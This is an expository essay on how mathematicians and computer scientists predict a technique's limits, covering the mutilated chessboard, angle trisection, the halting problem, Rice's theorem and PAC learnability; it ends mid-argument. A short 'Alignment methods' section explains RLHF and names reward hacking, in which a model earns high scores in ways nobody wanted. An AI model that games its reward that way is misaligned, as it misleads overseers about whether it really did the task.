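# Predicting the limits of a technique before it is tried

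## What does it mean to know a technique's limits in advance?

Predicting a technique's limits means working out, before anyone tries it on a problem, whether it can solve that problem. Mathematicians have done this with certainty for some techniques, but for many others the best available prediction is weaker, and people have to act on it anyway. The mutilated chessboard, a puzzle that the philosopher Max Black published in 1946, is a small example where the prediction is certain.

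If you remove two diagonally opposite corners from an ordinary chessboard, 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, cannot cover the 62 squares that remain. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour wherever it lies, so 31 dominoes would need 31 squares of each colour.

A domino can lie in 108 places on this board, and there are roughly 10²⁷ ways to choose 31 of those places, but the argument makes it unnecessary to try any of them. The same short argument also applies to infinitely many other boards. If n is even, an n × n board without its opposite corners has n²/2 squares of one colour and n²/2 − 2 of the other, so dominoes cannot cover it. (If n is odd, an odd number of squares remains, which dominoes cannot cover in any case.)

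A technique is a class of methods that share a set of permitted moves. In this example, it includes all the ways of laying whole dominoes on the squares without overlap or overhang. A problem family is the set of cases that the technique has to handle, such as all the even boards with opposite corners missing, rather than just the 8 × 8 board. A limit is something that the technique cannot do, so a small change in the permitted moves can remove it. For example, if the player may saw one domino in half, thirty-one dominoes can cover the 8 × 8 board with its opposite corners missing. The six complete rows take four dominoes each, the two short rows take three each with one square left over, and the two halves fill the gaps.

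### Three kinds of limit

The colour argument shows that whole dominoes cannot cover the board, however much time or skill someone has. Many limits that matter in practice are weaker, including the one a computer faces if it has to discover this impossibility itself.

The usual approach is to translate the puzzle into propositional logic, the logic of statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". The programmer creates a true-or-false variable for each place where a domino can lie, and requires that, for every square, exactly one of the variables for placements covering it is true. These requirements become a long list of clauses, which join variables or their negations by "or". A program called a SAT (satisfiability) solver then searches for values that make every clause true, or for a proof that none exist. Many solvers rely on a single proof rule called resolution, by which "A or x" and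 "B or not x" together imply "A or B". If a chain of these steps ends in a contradiction, the tiling is impossible.

Resolution can prove every one of these boards impossible, but the proofs become very long as the boards grow. The encoding contains no colours, as Heule, Kiesl and Biere point out in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, so a solver would have to find that abstraction unaided. In 2004 Alekhnovich published a proof that the puzzle is exponentially hard for resolution. This is a lower bound, a proof that any method in a class needs at least a given amount of some resource. In practice, no solver in the 2018 SAT Competition managed the boards with 19 or 20 squares to a side within 5,000 seconds. Kissat, a widely used solver, can solve the 20 × 20 board, but its proof has more than 65 million clauses, according to *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026).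 The limit here is on what a technique can do within given resources. More computing time extends it only a little, because exponential growth soon overtakes the increase.

This limit also applies only to one class of methods. Heule and colleagues used a proof system with a stronger rule, which lets a solver discard an arrangement if an equivalent one could always take its place. Two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other, fill the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side, so the solver can rule out the horizontal pair everywhere on the board and still find a solution if one exists. With this swap and one other like it, the number of added clauses grows only as the cube of n, and a proof for the 50 × 50 board took about a second to produce. Bryant and colleagues instead added new variables to their proofs to keep a running count modulo 3. They generated proofs for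 boards with more than 1,000 squares to a side, but their checking software became too slow to validate any beyond 420.

A technique may also succeed now and then and still be of little use. *Insight Problem Solving* (Batchelder and Alexander, 2012) describes a puzzle in which ten volumes of an encyclopedia, of 100 pages each, stand in order on a shelf. A worm eats its way from the first page of volume 1 to the last page of volume 10, and the solver must say how many sheets of paper it eats through. The answer is 402. The first page of volume 1, as it stands on the shelf, is on the side next to volume 2, and the last page of volume 10 is on the side next to volume 9. The worm therefore eats through only the eight volumes in between, at 50 sheets each, and one more sheet at either end. Over more than 25 years Batchelder gave this puzzle to more than 2,000 students, and only one solved it in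 the ten minutes or so that he allowed. Ten minutes of unaided thought can therefore solve the puzzle, but not reliably. A claim about a technique's reliability means little unless it states how often the technique succeeds, and on which cases or for which people.

### What one success or one failure shows

The bookworm puzzle also shows why failures are poor evidence of a limit. If the one successful student had stayed at home that day, Batchelder would have recorded some 2,000 failures and no success. He would have had the same record if he had asked those students to tile the mutilated chessboard, which is impossible, so he could not have used the number of failures to tell which task had a solution.

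A technique is a class of methods, so a single success is enough to show that it can solve a problem. Showing that it cannot requires ruling out every method in the class, and a failed attempt rules out only one. Still, if many competent people have tried many different methods and failed, it becomes more reasonable to expect the next attempt to fail. How much more reasonable depends on how much of the class those attempts covered, which often nobody knows.

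The asymmetry is reversed for claims about a whole family of problems. If a programmer claims that a solver works on every board, one failure refutes the claim, but a thousand successes do not prove it.

### Worst cases, efficiency and reduction

Whether a technique works on a family of problems depends on which problems in the family one means. The worst case is its performance on the hardest input, while the average case is its average performance over inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Someone looking for a name in an unsorted list of 1,000 must read all 1,000 entries in the worst case, but only about 500 on average if the name is equally likely to be anywhere in the list.

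In this field, a method is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, n, which computer scientists call polynomial time. At n = 50, a method that takes n³ steps needs 125,000 of them, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10¹⁵. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps also counts as efficient, though it would be useless in practice.

A reduction turns one problem into another, so that solving the second would solve the first. Domino tiling, for example, reduces to a matching problem if we draw a dot for every square, join the dots of neighbouring squares, and look for a set of lines that touches each dot exactly once. Matching has efficient algorithms, so domino tiling does too. Reductions can also show that a problem is hard. If a problem known to be hard reduces efficiently to another, the other must be hard too. Translating the chessboard into clauses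 for a SAT solver goes the other way, turning an easy problem into an instance of a hard one, so we can't infer from it how hard the chessboard problem is.

SAT solvers work on satisfiability, a problem to which every problem whose solutions are quick to check can be efficiently reduced. Whether all such problems can also be solved efficiently is the open question of whether P equals NP. If it does not, no algorithm can decide every case of satisfiability in polynomial time. Yet, as *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) notes, a number of algorithms perform well on large classes of instances. This is possible because the limit concerns the worst case. The size of a formula is also a poor guide to whether it will be hard to solve. Heule and colleagues remark that solvers routinely handle gigantic formulas from real applications but fail on problems that look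 easy. Someone who took the worst-case result as a forecast for ordinary use would have given up on a useful tool.

### Four grounds for a prediction

Predictions about what a technique can do rest on proof, evidence short of proof, extrapolation from measurements, or the judgement of experts who reason from general principles. People often combine these. The chessboard and the programs that have difficulty with it provide an example of each.

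The colour argument and Alekhnovich's lower bound for resolution are both proofs. A proof gives certainty, but only about the methods it covers. It can still cover a very wide range of methods. Some yes-or-no questions are undecidable, meaning no single algorithm answers every case correctly, and some classes of functions are not learnable, meaning no learner can be counted on to come close to the best function in the class from finitely many examples.

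The assumption that P and NP differ rigorously implies that no efficient algorithm solves every case of satisfiability. Nobody has proved the assumption, but most computer scientists believe it and plan accordingly. Such a conclusion is as secure as the assumption it depends on. This assumption is rather secure, but others may be little more than working guesses.

Anyone who plots the size of Kissat's proofs against the size of the board can extend the curve and predict, without a theorem, that the solver will not finish a 40 × 40 board in any reasonable time. That prediction assumes the pattern continues. Alekhnovich's theorem makes the assumption much safer, because it explains why the curve rises as it does for solvers that depend on resolution. The curve does not predict how solvers of another design will perform. In the tests in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), the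 baseline solved two of five mutilated-chessboard instances, while a specialised solver that wrote its proofs in a different format solved all five.

Expert judgement came well before any theorem or curve. In *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures* (1964), John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, conjectured that the puzzle would be very difficult for programmed proof procedures. The usual argument depends on parity and counting, and he thought it did not readily translate into the predicate calculus, the formal language in which he stated the puzzle. He offered it as a challenge to optimists who expected general proof procedures to yield significant theorems. Some forty years later, Alekhnovich's proof confirmed the conjecture for resolution. The conjecture was too broad, though, because the obstacle McCarthy found does not stop programs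 with richer rules, which now handle boards far larger than the one he had in mind.

### Alignment methods

The same questions arise about attempts to control the behaviour of AI systems. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting one piece at a time. An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI system act as its developers or users intend. One prominent method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains the model on human preference ratings. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, annotators choose the better of two answers to the same question. A reward model learns from these choices to give every answer a score r. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so equal scores mean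 even odds and a large gap means near-certainty. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The learned scores replace a reward rule that a programmer would otherwise write by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, covers difficulties including reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways that nobody wanted, and disagreement between annotators.

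A failed attempt at the domino puzzle wastes only a few minutes, and the uncovered squares are easy to see. When an alignment method fails, the harm may be greater and the failure harder to see. An annotator who cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one will sometimes reward the wrong one, and the ratings will look just as good as before. If the system also controls something important, the first failure anyone notices may be irreversible. A long run of good behaviour does not establish that a method keeps the system within its instructions, because that is a claim about every situation the system will meet. Even weak grounds for predicting a method's limits can therefore be useful, provided that people know how weak they are.

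## How can a proof rule out every method of a given kind?

An impossibility proof can cover methods that nobody has tried, because it relies on a property that all those methods share. The historian of mathematics Jesper Lützen gives a small example in *Mathematical Impossibility in History and in the Classroom* (2011). Suppose someone is looking for a whole number whose square leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. Trying 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives remainders of 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the search could go on forever. But every whole number has the form 2n or 2n + 1. The squares of these are 4n² and 4(n² + n) + 1, so the remainder is always 0 or 1.

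This rules out infinitely many numbers. Ruling out infinitely many methods takes more work, and mathematicians have several ways of doing it.

### Invariants: trisecting an angle

An invariant is a property that no permitted move can change. The colour balance in the chessboard puzzle is one example, and angle trisection has a less obvious one.

An ancient Greek problem is to divide any given angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. The rules allow a line through two points already on the page, and a circle centred on one such point with a radius equal to the distance between two of them. The points where these lines and circles cross can be used in later steps. A construction can have any finite number of steps, so nobody could check all the constructions one by one.

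The proof turns the geometry into algebra, starting by giving the first two points the coordinates (0, 0) and (1, 0). Scott (2015), in *Impossible Constructions*, works out which operations are needed to find the coordinates of each kind of crossing. Finding where two lines cross takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A line and a circle lead to a quadratic equation, which may also require a square root. With two circles, subtracting one equation from the other removes x² and y² and leaves the equation of a line, which reduces this case to the previous one. Each new point therefore requires at most one new square root.

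The degree of a number is the degree of the simplest polynomial with whole-number coefficients that has it as a root. For example, √2 has degree 2, because it is a root of x² − 2, and the cube root of 2 has degree 3. A collection of numbers closed under arithmetic also has a degree, which is the number of terms needed to write all its members with fractions as coefficients. The numbers a + b√2 need two terms. If a later step adds √3, the numbers become a + b√2 + c√3 + d√6, which need four. Each new square root doubles the number of terms, so after any number of steps the degree of the collection is a power of two. The degree of any number in the collection must divide the collection's degree, so the invariant is that every number's degree is also a power of two.

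Math Scholar's *Simple proofs* (2025) applies it to an angle of 60 degrees, which is easy to construct as the corner of an equilateral triangle. Anyone who could trisect it would have an angle of 20 degrees, and could then mark off a length of cos 20°. A standard formula gives cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ. If θ is 20° and x is cos 20°, the left side is cos 60°, or 1/2, so

8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0.

If this cubic could be factored using fractions as coefficients, one factor would be linear, so some fraction would be a root. In lowest terms, its numerator would divide 1 and its denominator would divide 8. The only candidates are ±1, ±1/2, ±1/4 and ±1/8, and none of them is a root (for example, x = 1 gives 1 and x = 1/2 gives −3). The cubic therefore has no such factors, meaning it is irreducible, so cos 20° has degree 3. Since 3 is not a power of two, no compass-and-straightedge construction can trisect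 an angle of 60 degrees.

Some angles can still be trisected. A right angle is easy, because a third of it is 30 degrees, which is half the angle of an equilateral triangle. Scott warns students not to confuse the true statement that some angles cannot be trisected with the false statement that none can. Other tools remove the limit. Paper folding, for example, can trisect any angle, because a single fold can place two given points on two given lines at once, which amounts to solving a cubic equation.

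An invariant can prove that a task is impossible, but a task that passes the invariant's test may still be impossible. Every number that can be constructed with compass and straightedge has a degree over the rationals that is a power of 2, yet some numbers of degree 4 cannot be constructed. Similarly, dominoes can tile a chessboard with squares removed only if equal numbers of each colour remain, because each domino covers one square of each colour. If you remove the two squares next to a corner and two squares of the corner's colour, but leave the corner itself, the colours balance, but no domino can cover the corner.

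### How "impossible" became an answer

The French mathematician Pierre Wantzel published the first proof that a straightedge and compass cannot trisect every angle in 1837, when he was an engineering student in Paris. He proved the general rule about powers of two and applied it to trisection and to constructing a cube with twice the volume of a given one. Hardly anyone noticed the proof for a century (Lützen 2009, *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?*), although both problems were famous and about 2,000 years old, and the proof appeared in one of the two leading mathematics journals of the time.

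Most mathematicians had long believed that the constructions were impossible. In about 340 AD, Pappus said that compass and straightedge could not trisect an angle, and made fun of a colleague who had tried. He gave no sign of thinking that this needed a proof. In 1775 the Académie des Sciences in Paris stopped reviewing attempts at trisection, at doubling the cube and at squaring the circle (constructing a square with the area of a given circle). All three are impossible, as the Académie believed, but it had no valid proof for any of them. Wantzel's proof came 62 years later, and Ferdinand Lindemann's proof about the circle came 107 years later.

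Lützen considers several reasons for the neglect. Wantzel was little known outside Paris and died at 33, and some of his contemporaries may have thought that someone had already proved the result. Lützen thinks the main reason was that mathematicians saw their work as finding solutions, so they regarded a proof that no solution existed as a comment about mathematics rather than a contribution to it. The evidence for this is partly that mathematicians wrote so little about the result, but it also fits how Carl Friedrich Gauss treated a similar one. In 1801 Gauss published a method for constructing certain regular polygons and said he could prove that the others were impossible. He left out that proof, supposedly for lack of space, and gave the result only to save people from wasted effort.

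The Greeks did not object to impossibility proofs in general, since they had proved that no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. Wantzel's proof rules out a construction rather than a length. Lützen suggests that people found it harder to accept that mathematics could settle whether a construction exists, and harder still to accept that it could settle whether a proof exists.

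The Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel helped change this by rephrasing the problem. Earlier mathematicians had looked for a formula, using only arithmetic and roots, that would solve every equation of the fifth degree. Abel thought they should first ask whether such a formula existed, because that question has an answer either way. He proved that it does not exist. By 1900 David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of the time, was counting impossibility proofs as full solutions.

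### Counting: sorting five items

Counting arguments show that a method cannot gather enough information to tell all the possible cases apart. Suppose a wine taster wants to rank five different wines but cannot give any wine a score, and can only compare two at a time and say which is better.

Five items have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so six comparisons can produce at most 2⁶ = 64 sequences of results. At least two of the 120 orders must then produce the same sequence. The taster would give the same answer for both, so at least one answer would be wrong. Any method that always works therefore needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case, which allow up to 128 sequences.

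Seven comparisons are also enough to sort five items. We compare A with B and C with D, then compare the two winners. Suppose that B beats A, D beats C and D beats B, so that A < B < D and C < D. We then place E in the chain A, B, D by comparing it with B and then with either A or D, which brings the total to five comparisons. C must go somewhere below D, where there are at most three other items, so two more comparisons are enough to place it.

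The counting bound cannot always be reached. For twelve items it is 29 comparisons, but the true minimum is 30. Unlike some lower bounds, it is nearly as strict on average as in the worst case. If all 120 orders of five items are equally likely, no method can average fewer than about 6.9 comparisons.

For a million items, the same argument gives a minimum of about 18.5 million comparisons. But if the items are eight-digit customer numbers, a computer can sort them without comparing any two. It puts the numbers into ten piles by their last digit, stacks the piles in order, and repeats this for each digit to the left, always keeping the existing order within a pile. After eight rounds the list is sorted, and the computer has read eight million digits. The bound doesn't cover this method because it applies only to methods that learn about the items by comparing them.

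### Self-reference: the halting problem

Hilbert believed that every mathematical problem could either be solved or be proved unsolvable. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel showed that, if a system of axioms is consistent and rich enough, some statements are independent of it, meaning that the axioms can neither prove nor refute them. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that some families of yes-or-no questions are undecidable. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input.

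A program that could always tell whether another program eventually stops would be very powerful. For example, a simple program can search the even numbers above 2 and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether it stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

To see why no program can do this, suppose that one could, and call it H. Given the text of any program P and any input x, H always finishes and correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program P and works as follows:

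1. D uses H to find out whether P halts when its input is P's own text.
2. If H outputs "halts", D enters an endless loop.
3. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.

If D stops when run on its own text, H must have output "runs forever", so H was wrong. If D never stops, H must have output "halts", which is also wrong. Since H was supposed to be right about every program, it cannot exist.

The proof doesn't use any details of how H works, so it also covers programs nobody has written yet, in languages nobody has designed yet, as long as an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could run them.

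### From halting to Rice's theorem

A reduction can extend this result to other questions. Suppose a programmer wants a tool, R, that always determines correctly whether any given program sorts every list it receives. R would also solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program P halts on input x, the programmer could write a program N that takes a list, runs P on x, ignores the result, and then sorts the list by a method already known to work.

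If P halts on x, N reaches its second step and sorts every list. If P runs forever, N never reaches that step and sorts nothing. R could therefore determine whether P halts on x by examining the text of N. No program can determine this for every P and x, so R cannot exist.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised this argument in his doctoral dissertation of 1951. His theorem applies to any property of programs that meets two conditions:

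- The property depends only on a program's behaviour, meaning which output it gives for each input, if it gives one at all. If two programs behave identically, either both have the property or neither does.
- The property is non-trivial, meaning that at least one program has it and at least one does not.

Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. The proof is the one just given, with a different program in place of the sorting method. Consider a program that loops forever on every input. If it lacks the property, choose a program Q that has it, and otherwise choose a Q that lacks it. Let N run P on x and then behave like Q. N behaves like Q if P halts on x and like the endless loop if it does not, so an algorithm that could decide whether N has the property could also decide whether P halts on x.

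The first condition excludes many useful questions. Whether a program's text contains a certain command is not a question about behaviour in this sense, and a computer can answer it by reading the text. Whether a program stops within 1,000 steps on a given input is also excluded, because two programs can give the same outputs at different speeds. A computer can answer that question by running the program for 1,000 steps.

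Rice's theorem also leaves people free to prove things about particular programs, because it rules out only a single procedure that would give the right answer for every program. For example, one simple sorting program takes the items one at a time and inserts each in its proper place among those before it. If the first k items are in order, the first k + 1 are in order after the program inserts the next one, so the whole list is in order at the end. This proves that the program sorts every list.

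Undecidability differs from the limit on trisection. No compass-and-straightedge construction can trisect a 60-degree angle, whereas for any one program and input, either an algorithm that always outputs "halts" or one that always outputs "runs forever" gives the right answer. But no single algorithm can determine which answer is right for every program and input.

### Four questions to ask about an impossibility result

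Whether an impossibility result applies to a practical problem depends on which methods and cases it covers, what it requires of a method, and what it assumes.

| Result | Methods | Cases | Demand | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trisection | Finite constructions with compass and unmarked straightedge | Angles in general, and some single angles such as 60° | Exactly one third of the angle | The rules of plane geometry |
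| Sorting five items | Methods that learn only by comparing two items | The worst of the 120 orders | Always the right order, in fewer than seven comparisons | The items differ, and any order can occur |
| Halting | All algorithms | Every program with every input | Always an answer, and always the right one | Programs have unlimited memory |
| Rice's theorem | All algorithms | Every program | Always an answer, and always the right one | The property is behavioural and non-trivial, and programs have unlimited memory |

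Lützen thinks that amateurs who keep trying to square the circle usually believe they have been told that the problem has no solution, when mathematicians mean only that methods of a particular type cannot solve it. Professionals can also make mistakes about which cases a proof covers. Wantzel himself remarked that the cubic equation for trisection is irreducible whenever the quantity given in the problem is algebraic (the root of some polynomial with whole-number coefficients). Lützen points out that this is false. If it were true, even a right angle could not be trisected with ruler and compass. People who cite Rice's theorem to argue that AI systems cannot be aligned also need to say whether they mean one particular system or every possible program.

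A slightly weaker demand can make a problem easy. Halving an angle with a compass and straightedge is simple, and 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … adds up to 1/3, so repeated halving can approximate a third of an angle. For a 60-degree angle, the first four of these parts add up to about 19.92 degrees, which is close enough to 20 for most drawings. Similarly, a tool for checking programs can always finish and never approve a faulty one if it is allowed to reject some good ones. A tool that rejected everything would meet this demand, so a tool's practical value depends on how many good programs it accepts.

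The assumption about memory is false of every real computer. A machine with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many states, so if it runs long enough without stopping, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, we can find out whether it halts by waiting until it either stops or repeats a state. But even 300 bits of memory have about 10⁹⁰ possible states, so for most programs the wait is too long for this method to be useful in practice.

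Readers also have to assume that the proof is correct. Wantzel's proof had a gap, which Lützen describes in detail. Wantzel built a polynomial whose degree was a power of two and showed that any other polynomial sharing one of its roots must share all of them. He concluded that it was irreducible, which does not follow if the polynomial has repeated roots, as (x² − 2)² does. The Danish mathematician Julius Petersen gave a complete proof in 1877. He showed that Wantzel's polynomial must be a power of an irreducible one, apart from a constant factor. The degree of the irreducible polynomial therefore divides a power of two, and so is a power of two itself. Wantzel's theorem was true despite the gap. The American mathematician Robin Hartshorne pointed out the gap some 160 years after the proof appeared, and could find no one who had noticed it before him.

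## Can one know beforehand whether something can be learned from examples?

One can often prove beforehand that something can be learned from examples, and the proof also gives a number of examples that will be enough. The proofs about halting and trisection concern methods that must always be right. A learner has to judge cases it has never seen, so it can't be expected to always be right, and learning theory uses a weaker standard.

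Suppose a gardener wants to predict whether a tray of seeds will sprout. She has records of the temperature and result for past trays, and she assumes that the seeds sprout only between a lowest and a highest temperature. Each possible rule is therefore an interval on the temperature line, and learning means using the records to choose one. The records may be unrepresentative by chance, for instance if nearly all the trays stood in the same warm corner. Even with good records, she will probably misjudge the end points a little.

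In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition that allows for both problems, later called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In the version that Sterkenburg (2022) uses in *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners*, a class of rules is PAC learnable if there are a learner and a function m(ε, δ) that meet the following condition. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, and every probability distribution over labelled examples, if the learner receives at least m(ε, δ) independent examples from that distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ it outputs a rule whose error rate is at most ε above the lowest in the class.

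Here ε corresponds to "approximately" and δ to "probably". The same m has to be enough for every distribution, so the gardener can calculate it without knowing how the temperatures vary. But the error rate is measured on new examples from the same distribution as the old ones, so the guarantee doesn't hold if she learns from trays in a greenhouse and then sows outdoors. Other definitions of learning have different requirements. Learning a language in the limit, for example, doesn't require the learner to succeed by any set time.

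### How many examples are enough

The calculation is easiest if the class is finite and contains a rule that is always right. For example, a spam filter might reject every email containing a word from a blacklist, which can be any subset of 20 suspicious words. There are 2²⁰ possible blacklists, a little over a million. If one of them is perfect, the learner can find a blacklist that agrees with every example so far by starting with all 20 words and crossing out each one that appears in a legitimate email.

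The danger is that a bad blacklist has agreed with the examples by luck. If its error rate is above ε, it agrees with any one example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with all m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If the class H contains |H| rules, the chance that any bad rule survives is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

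For 2²⁰ blacklists, an error rate of 5% and a failure probability of 1%, the right side is (13.86 + 4.61)/0.05, so about 370 emails are enough. Doubling the number of blacklists adds only 14 emails, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the class's size. The bound holds for any class of this size and any learner that finds a rule agreeing with all the examples, although for some classes finding such a rule may take far more computation than is practical.

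If no blacklist is perfect, the learner has to compare the lists' error rates rather than discard a list at its first mistake. The usual bound is then m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², which comes to about 15,300 emails for the same figures.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

There are infinitely many intervals, so the gardener can't use either formula. Whether an infinite class can be learned depends on how many different ways its rules can label a given set of points. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points "yes" or "no", some rule in the class gives those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If the class shatters sets of every size, the dimension is infinite.

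Intervals have VC dimension 2. An interval can contain both 10 and 20 degrees, only the 10, only the 20, or neither, so intervals shatter this pair. But they cannot shatter any three points, because an interval that contains the lowest and the highest must also contain the middle one, which rules out the labels "yes, no, yes". Of the more than a million possible labellings of 20 points, intervals can produce only 211.

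Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 that, for yes-or-no classification, a class of rules is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The theorem needs some mild technical conditions, which every countable class meets, as Caro notes in *Undecidability of Learnability* (2021). If a class is learnable, even a learner that just picks a rule with the fewest mistakes on the examples will succeed.

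If some interval is always right, we can calculate directly how many records the gardener needs. She chooses the smallest interval that contains every temperature at which seeds sprouted. This lies inside the true interval, so she can err only near the true interval's two ends. Suppose we mark off a strip with probability ε/2 inside each end. If at least one record falls in each strip, her error rate is at most ε. The chance that at least one strip contains none of the m records is at most 2(1 − ε/2)ᵐ, which is below δ once m reaches (2/ε) × ln(2/δ). For ε = 5% and δ = 1%, she needs 212 records, fewer than for the million blacklists, even though there are infinitely many intervals.

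### There is no free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that learning is impossible when the VC dimension is infinite. For any learner, any sample size m and any domain of at least 2m points, there are a yes-or-no function and a distribution over the points for which the learner, given m examples of the function, has at least a 1/7 chance of producing a rule with an error rate of at least 1/8.

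The proof uses 2m equally likely points, each labelled by a coin toss. The learner sees at most m of the points, and their labels carry no information about the rest. It gets half of the unseen points wrong on average, so its average error rate is at least 1/4. This is an average over all labellings, so at least one labelling must give an average of 1/4 or more. An error rate can't exceed 1, so for the average to be 1/4, the rate must be 1/8 or more at least one time in seven. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters some set of 2m points for every m, so it contains a rule that produces the bad labelling, and no number of examples is enough.

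Learning can still succeed on the problems people actually meet. The theorem fixes the learner first and then finds a function on which it fails, and this function can be different for each learner. No function defeats every learner, because one that always outputs that function gets it right without any examples. The bad labellings also come from coin tosses, so the points already seen reveal nothing about the others, whereas seeds already seen do reveal something about other seeds. The theorem does show that a learner has to assume something about its problem. If the assumption is wrong, PAC learning guarantees only a rule nearly as good as the best in a poor class.

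### Can a computer decide whether a class is learnable?

Finding the VC dimension of intervals took a few lines. Shai Ben-David, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, recalled in the university's *Measuring AI's ability to learn is difficult* that researchers had long believed that once someone has described a learning task precisely, it is possible to determine whether a machine can learn it. Caro proved that no algorithm can do this for every class. His proof turns any program M into a class that is learnable exactly when M halts.

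Each rule in this class answers "yes" or "no" for every whole number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The class contains a modified version of every rule that answers "yes" for only finitely many numbers. The modified rule keeps the original answer for the number n if M is still running after n steps, and answers "no" if M has halted by then.

If M halts after exactly K steps, the rules can give any combination of answers for the numbers from 0 to K − 1, but they all give "no" from K onwards. The VC dimension is K, so the class is learnable. If M never halts, the class shatters every finite set of numbers, so its VC dimension is infinite and it is not learnable. A computer can write out a description of the class from the text of M, so an algorithm that decided learnability would also solve the halting problem.

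These rules are all ordinary, since a computer can evaluate any of them at n by running M for n steps. Caro used the same construction for online learning, where the learner predicts as the examples arrive, and for learning from a helpful teacher. Sterkenburg then showed that Rice's theorem gives a similar result for any definition of learnability. If a computer can list the rules of a base class, then either all the subclasses whose rules it can also list are learnable, or none are, or no algorithm can tell which are.

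For such classes in general, deciding learnability is even harder than the halting problem. A computer that tries every set of points and every rule will eventually find a shattered set of ten points if there is one, so it can confirm that a VC dimension is at least 10. But a result Marcus Schaefer published in 1999 implies that no search of this kind can reliably confirm that a dimension is finite, or that it is infinite.

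### Learnable, but not provably so

Caro's other construction replaces the program with a formal system F, a set of axioms and permitted proof steps from which a computer can list all the theorems. He numbers the pairs of theorems. Each rule keeps its answer for n if the nth pair consists of a statement and its negation, and otherwise answers "no".

If F is consistent, no such pair exists, so every rule always answers "no", and a learner can output that rule without seeing any examples. If F is inconsistent, every statement is provable in it, so there are infinitely many such pairs. The rules can give any combination of answers on these pairs, so the VC dimension is infinite. The class is therefore learnable exactly when F is consistent.

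Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system containing basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A proof in F that the class is learnable would also prove that F is consistent. So if F is consistent, the class is learnable, but F contains no proof of this. F could be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, on which nearly all of mathematics can rest. If ZFC is consistent, the resulting class contains a single, trivial rule, yet nobody can prove from ZFC that the class is learnable.

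There are also infinitely many classes for which ZFC can neither prove nor refute learnability, provided that everything it proves about whole numbers is true. Sterkenburg argues that if ZFC settled the question for every class, a computer could decide learnability by listing all the proofs until it reached the relevant one, but no computer can decide learnability for every class.

### A problem that depends on the size of infinity

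Two years before Caro's paper, Ben-David, Hrubeš, Moran and colleagues (2019) published a stranger example in *Learnability can be undecidable*. They imagined a website whose owner wants to show the advertisement that appeals to the largest share of visitors. Each advertisement appeals to a certain set of people, and the owner must choose one after seeing a sample of visitors. Ben-David and colleagues called this kind of problem "estimating the maximum", or EMX.

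In the abstract version, the visitors are points between 0 and 1, drawn from an unknown distribution that puts all its probability on finitely many points. The learner sees a sample of m points, where m is fixed in advance, and then has to name a finite set of points. With probability at least 2/3, that set must contain more than 2/3 of the distribution's probability.

If the points were whole numbers, this would be easy. The learner could name every whole number up to the largest one sampled, and three samples would be enough. This method fails only if at least a third of the probability lies above all three samples, which happens with a chance of at most (2/3)³, or 8/27. It does not work for points between 0 and 1, because infinitely many points lie below any of them except 0.

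*On a learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, uses a game to find out whether another trick would work. Alice receives a finite set of points and passes some of them to Bob, up to a fixed number. Bob must then name a finite set that contains all of Alice's points. The EMX problem is learnable exactly when they have a strategy that always wins. If the points are whole numbers, Alice passes only the largest, and Bob names every whole number up to it.

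For the points between 0 and 1, the answer depends on how many there are. Mathematicians write ℵ₀ for the size of the set of whole numbers, ℵ₁ for the next larger infinite size, then ℵ₂, and so on. The continuum hypothesis is that the set of points between 0 and 1 has size ℵ₁. If it is true, the points can be ordered so that only countably many come before each one, and every point can have a numbered list of its predecessors. When Alice receives three points, she finds the one that comes last in the ordering, x. The other two are on x's list, and she passes Bob x and whichever of them is further down the list. Bob names x and everything on its list up to and including the other point he received. This finite set contains the third point. By repeating this step, Bob can name a finite set containing all the points Alice receives, however many there are, while she passes only two.

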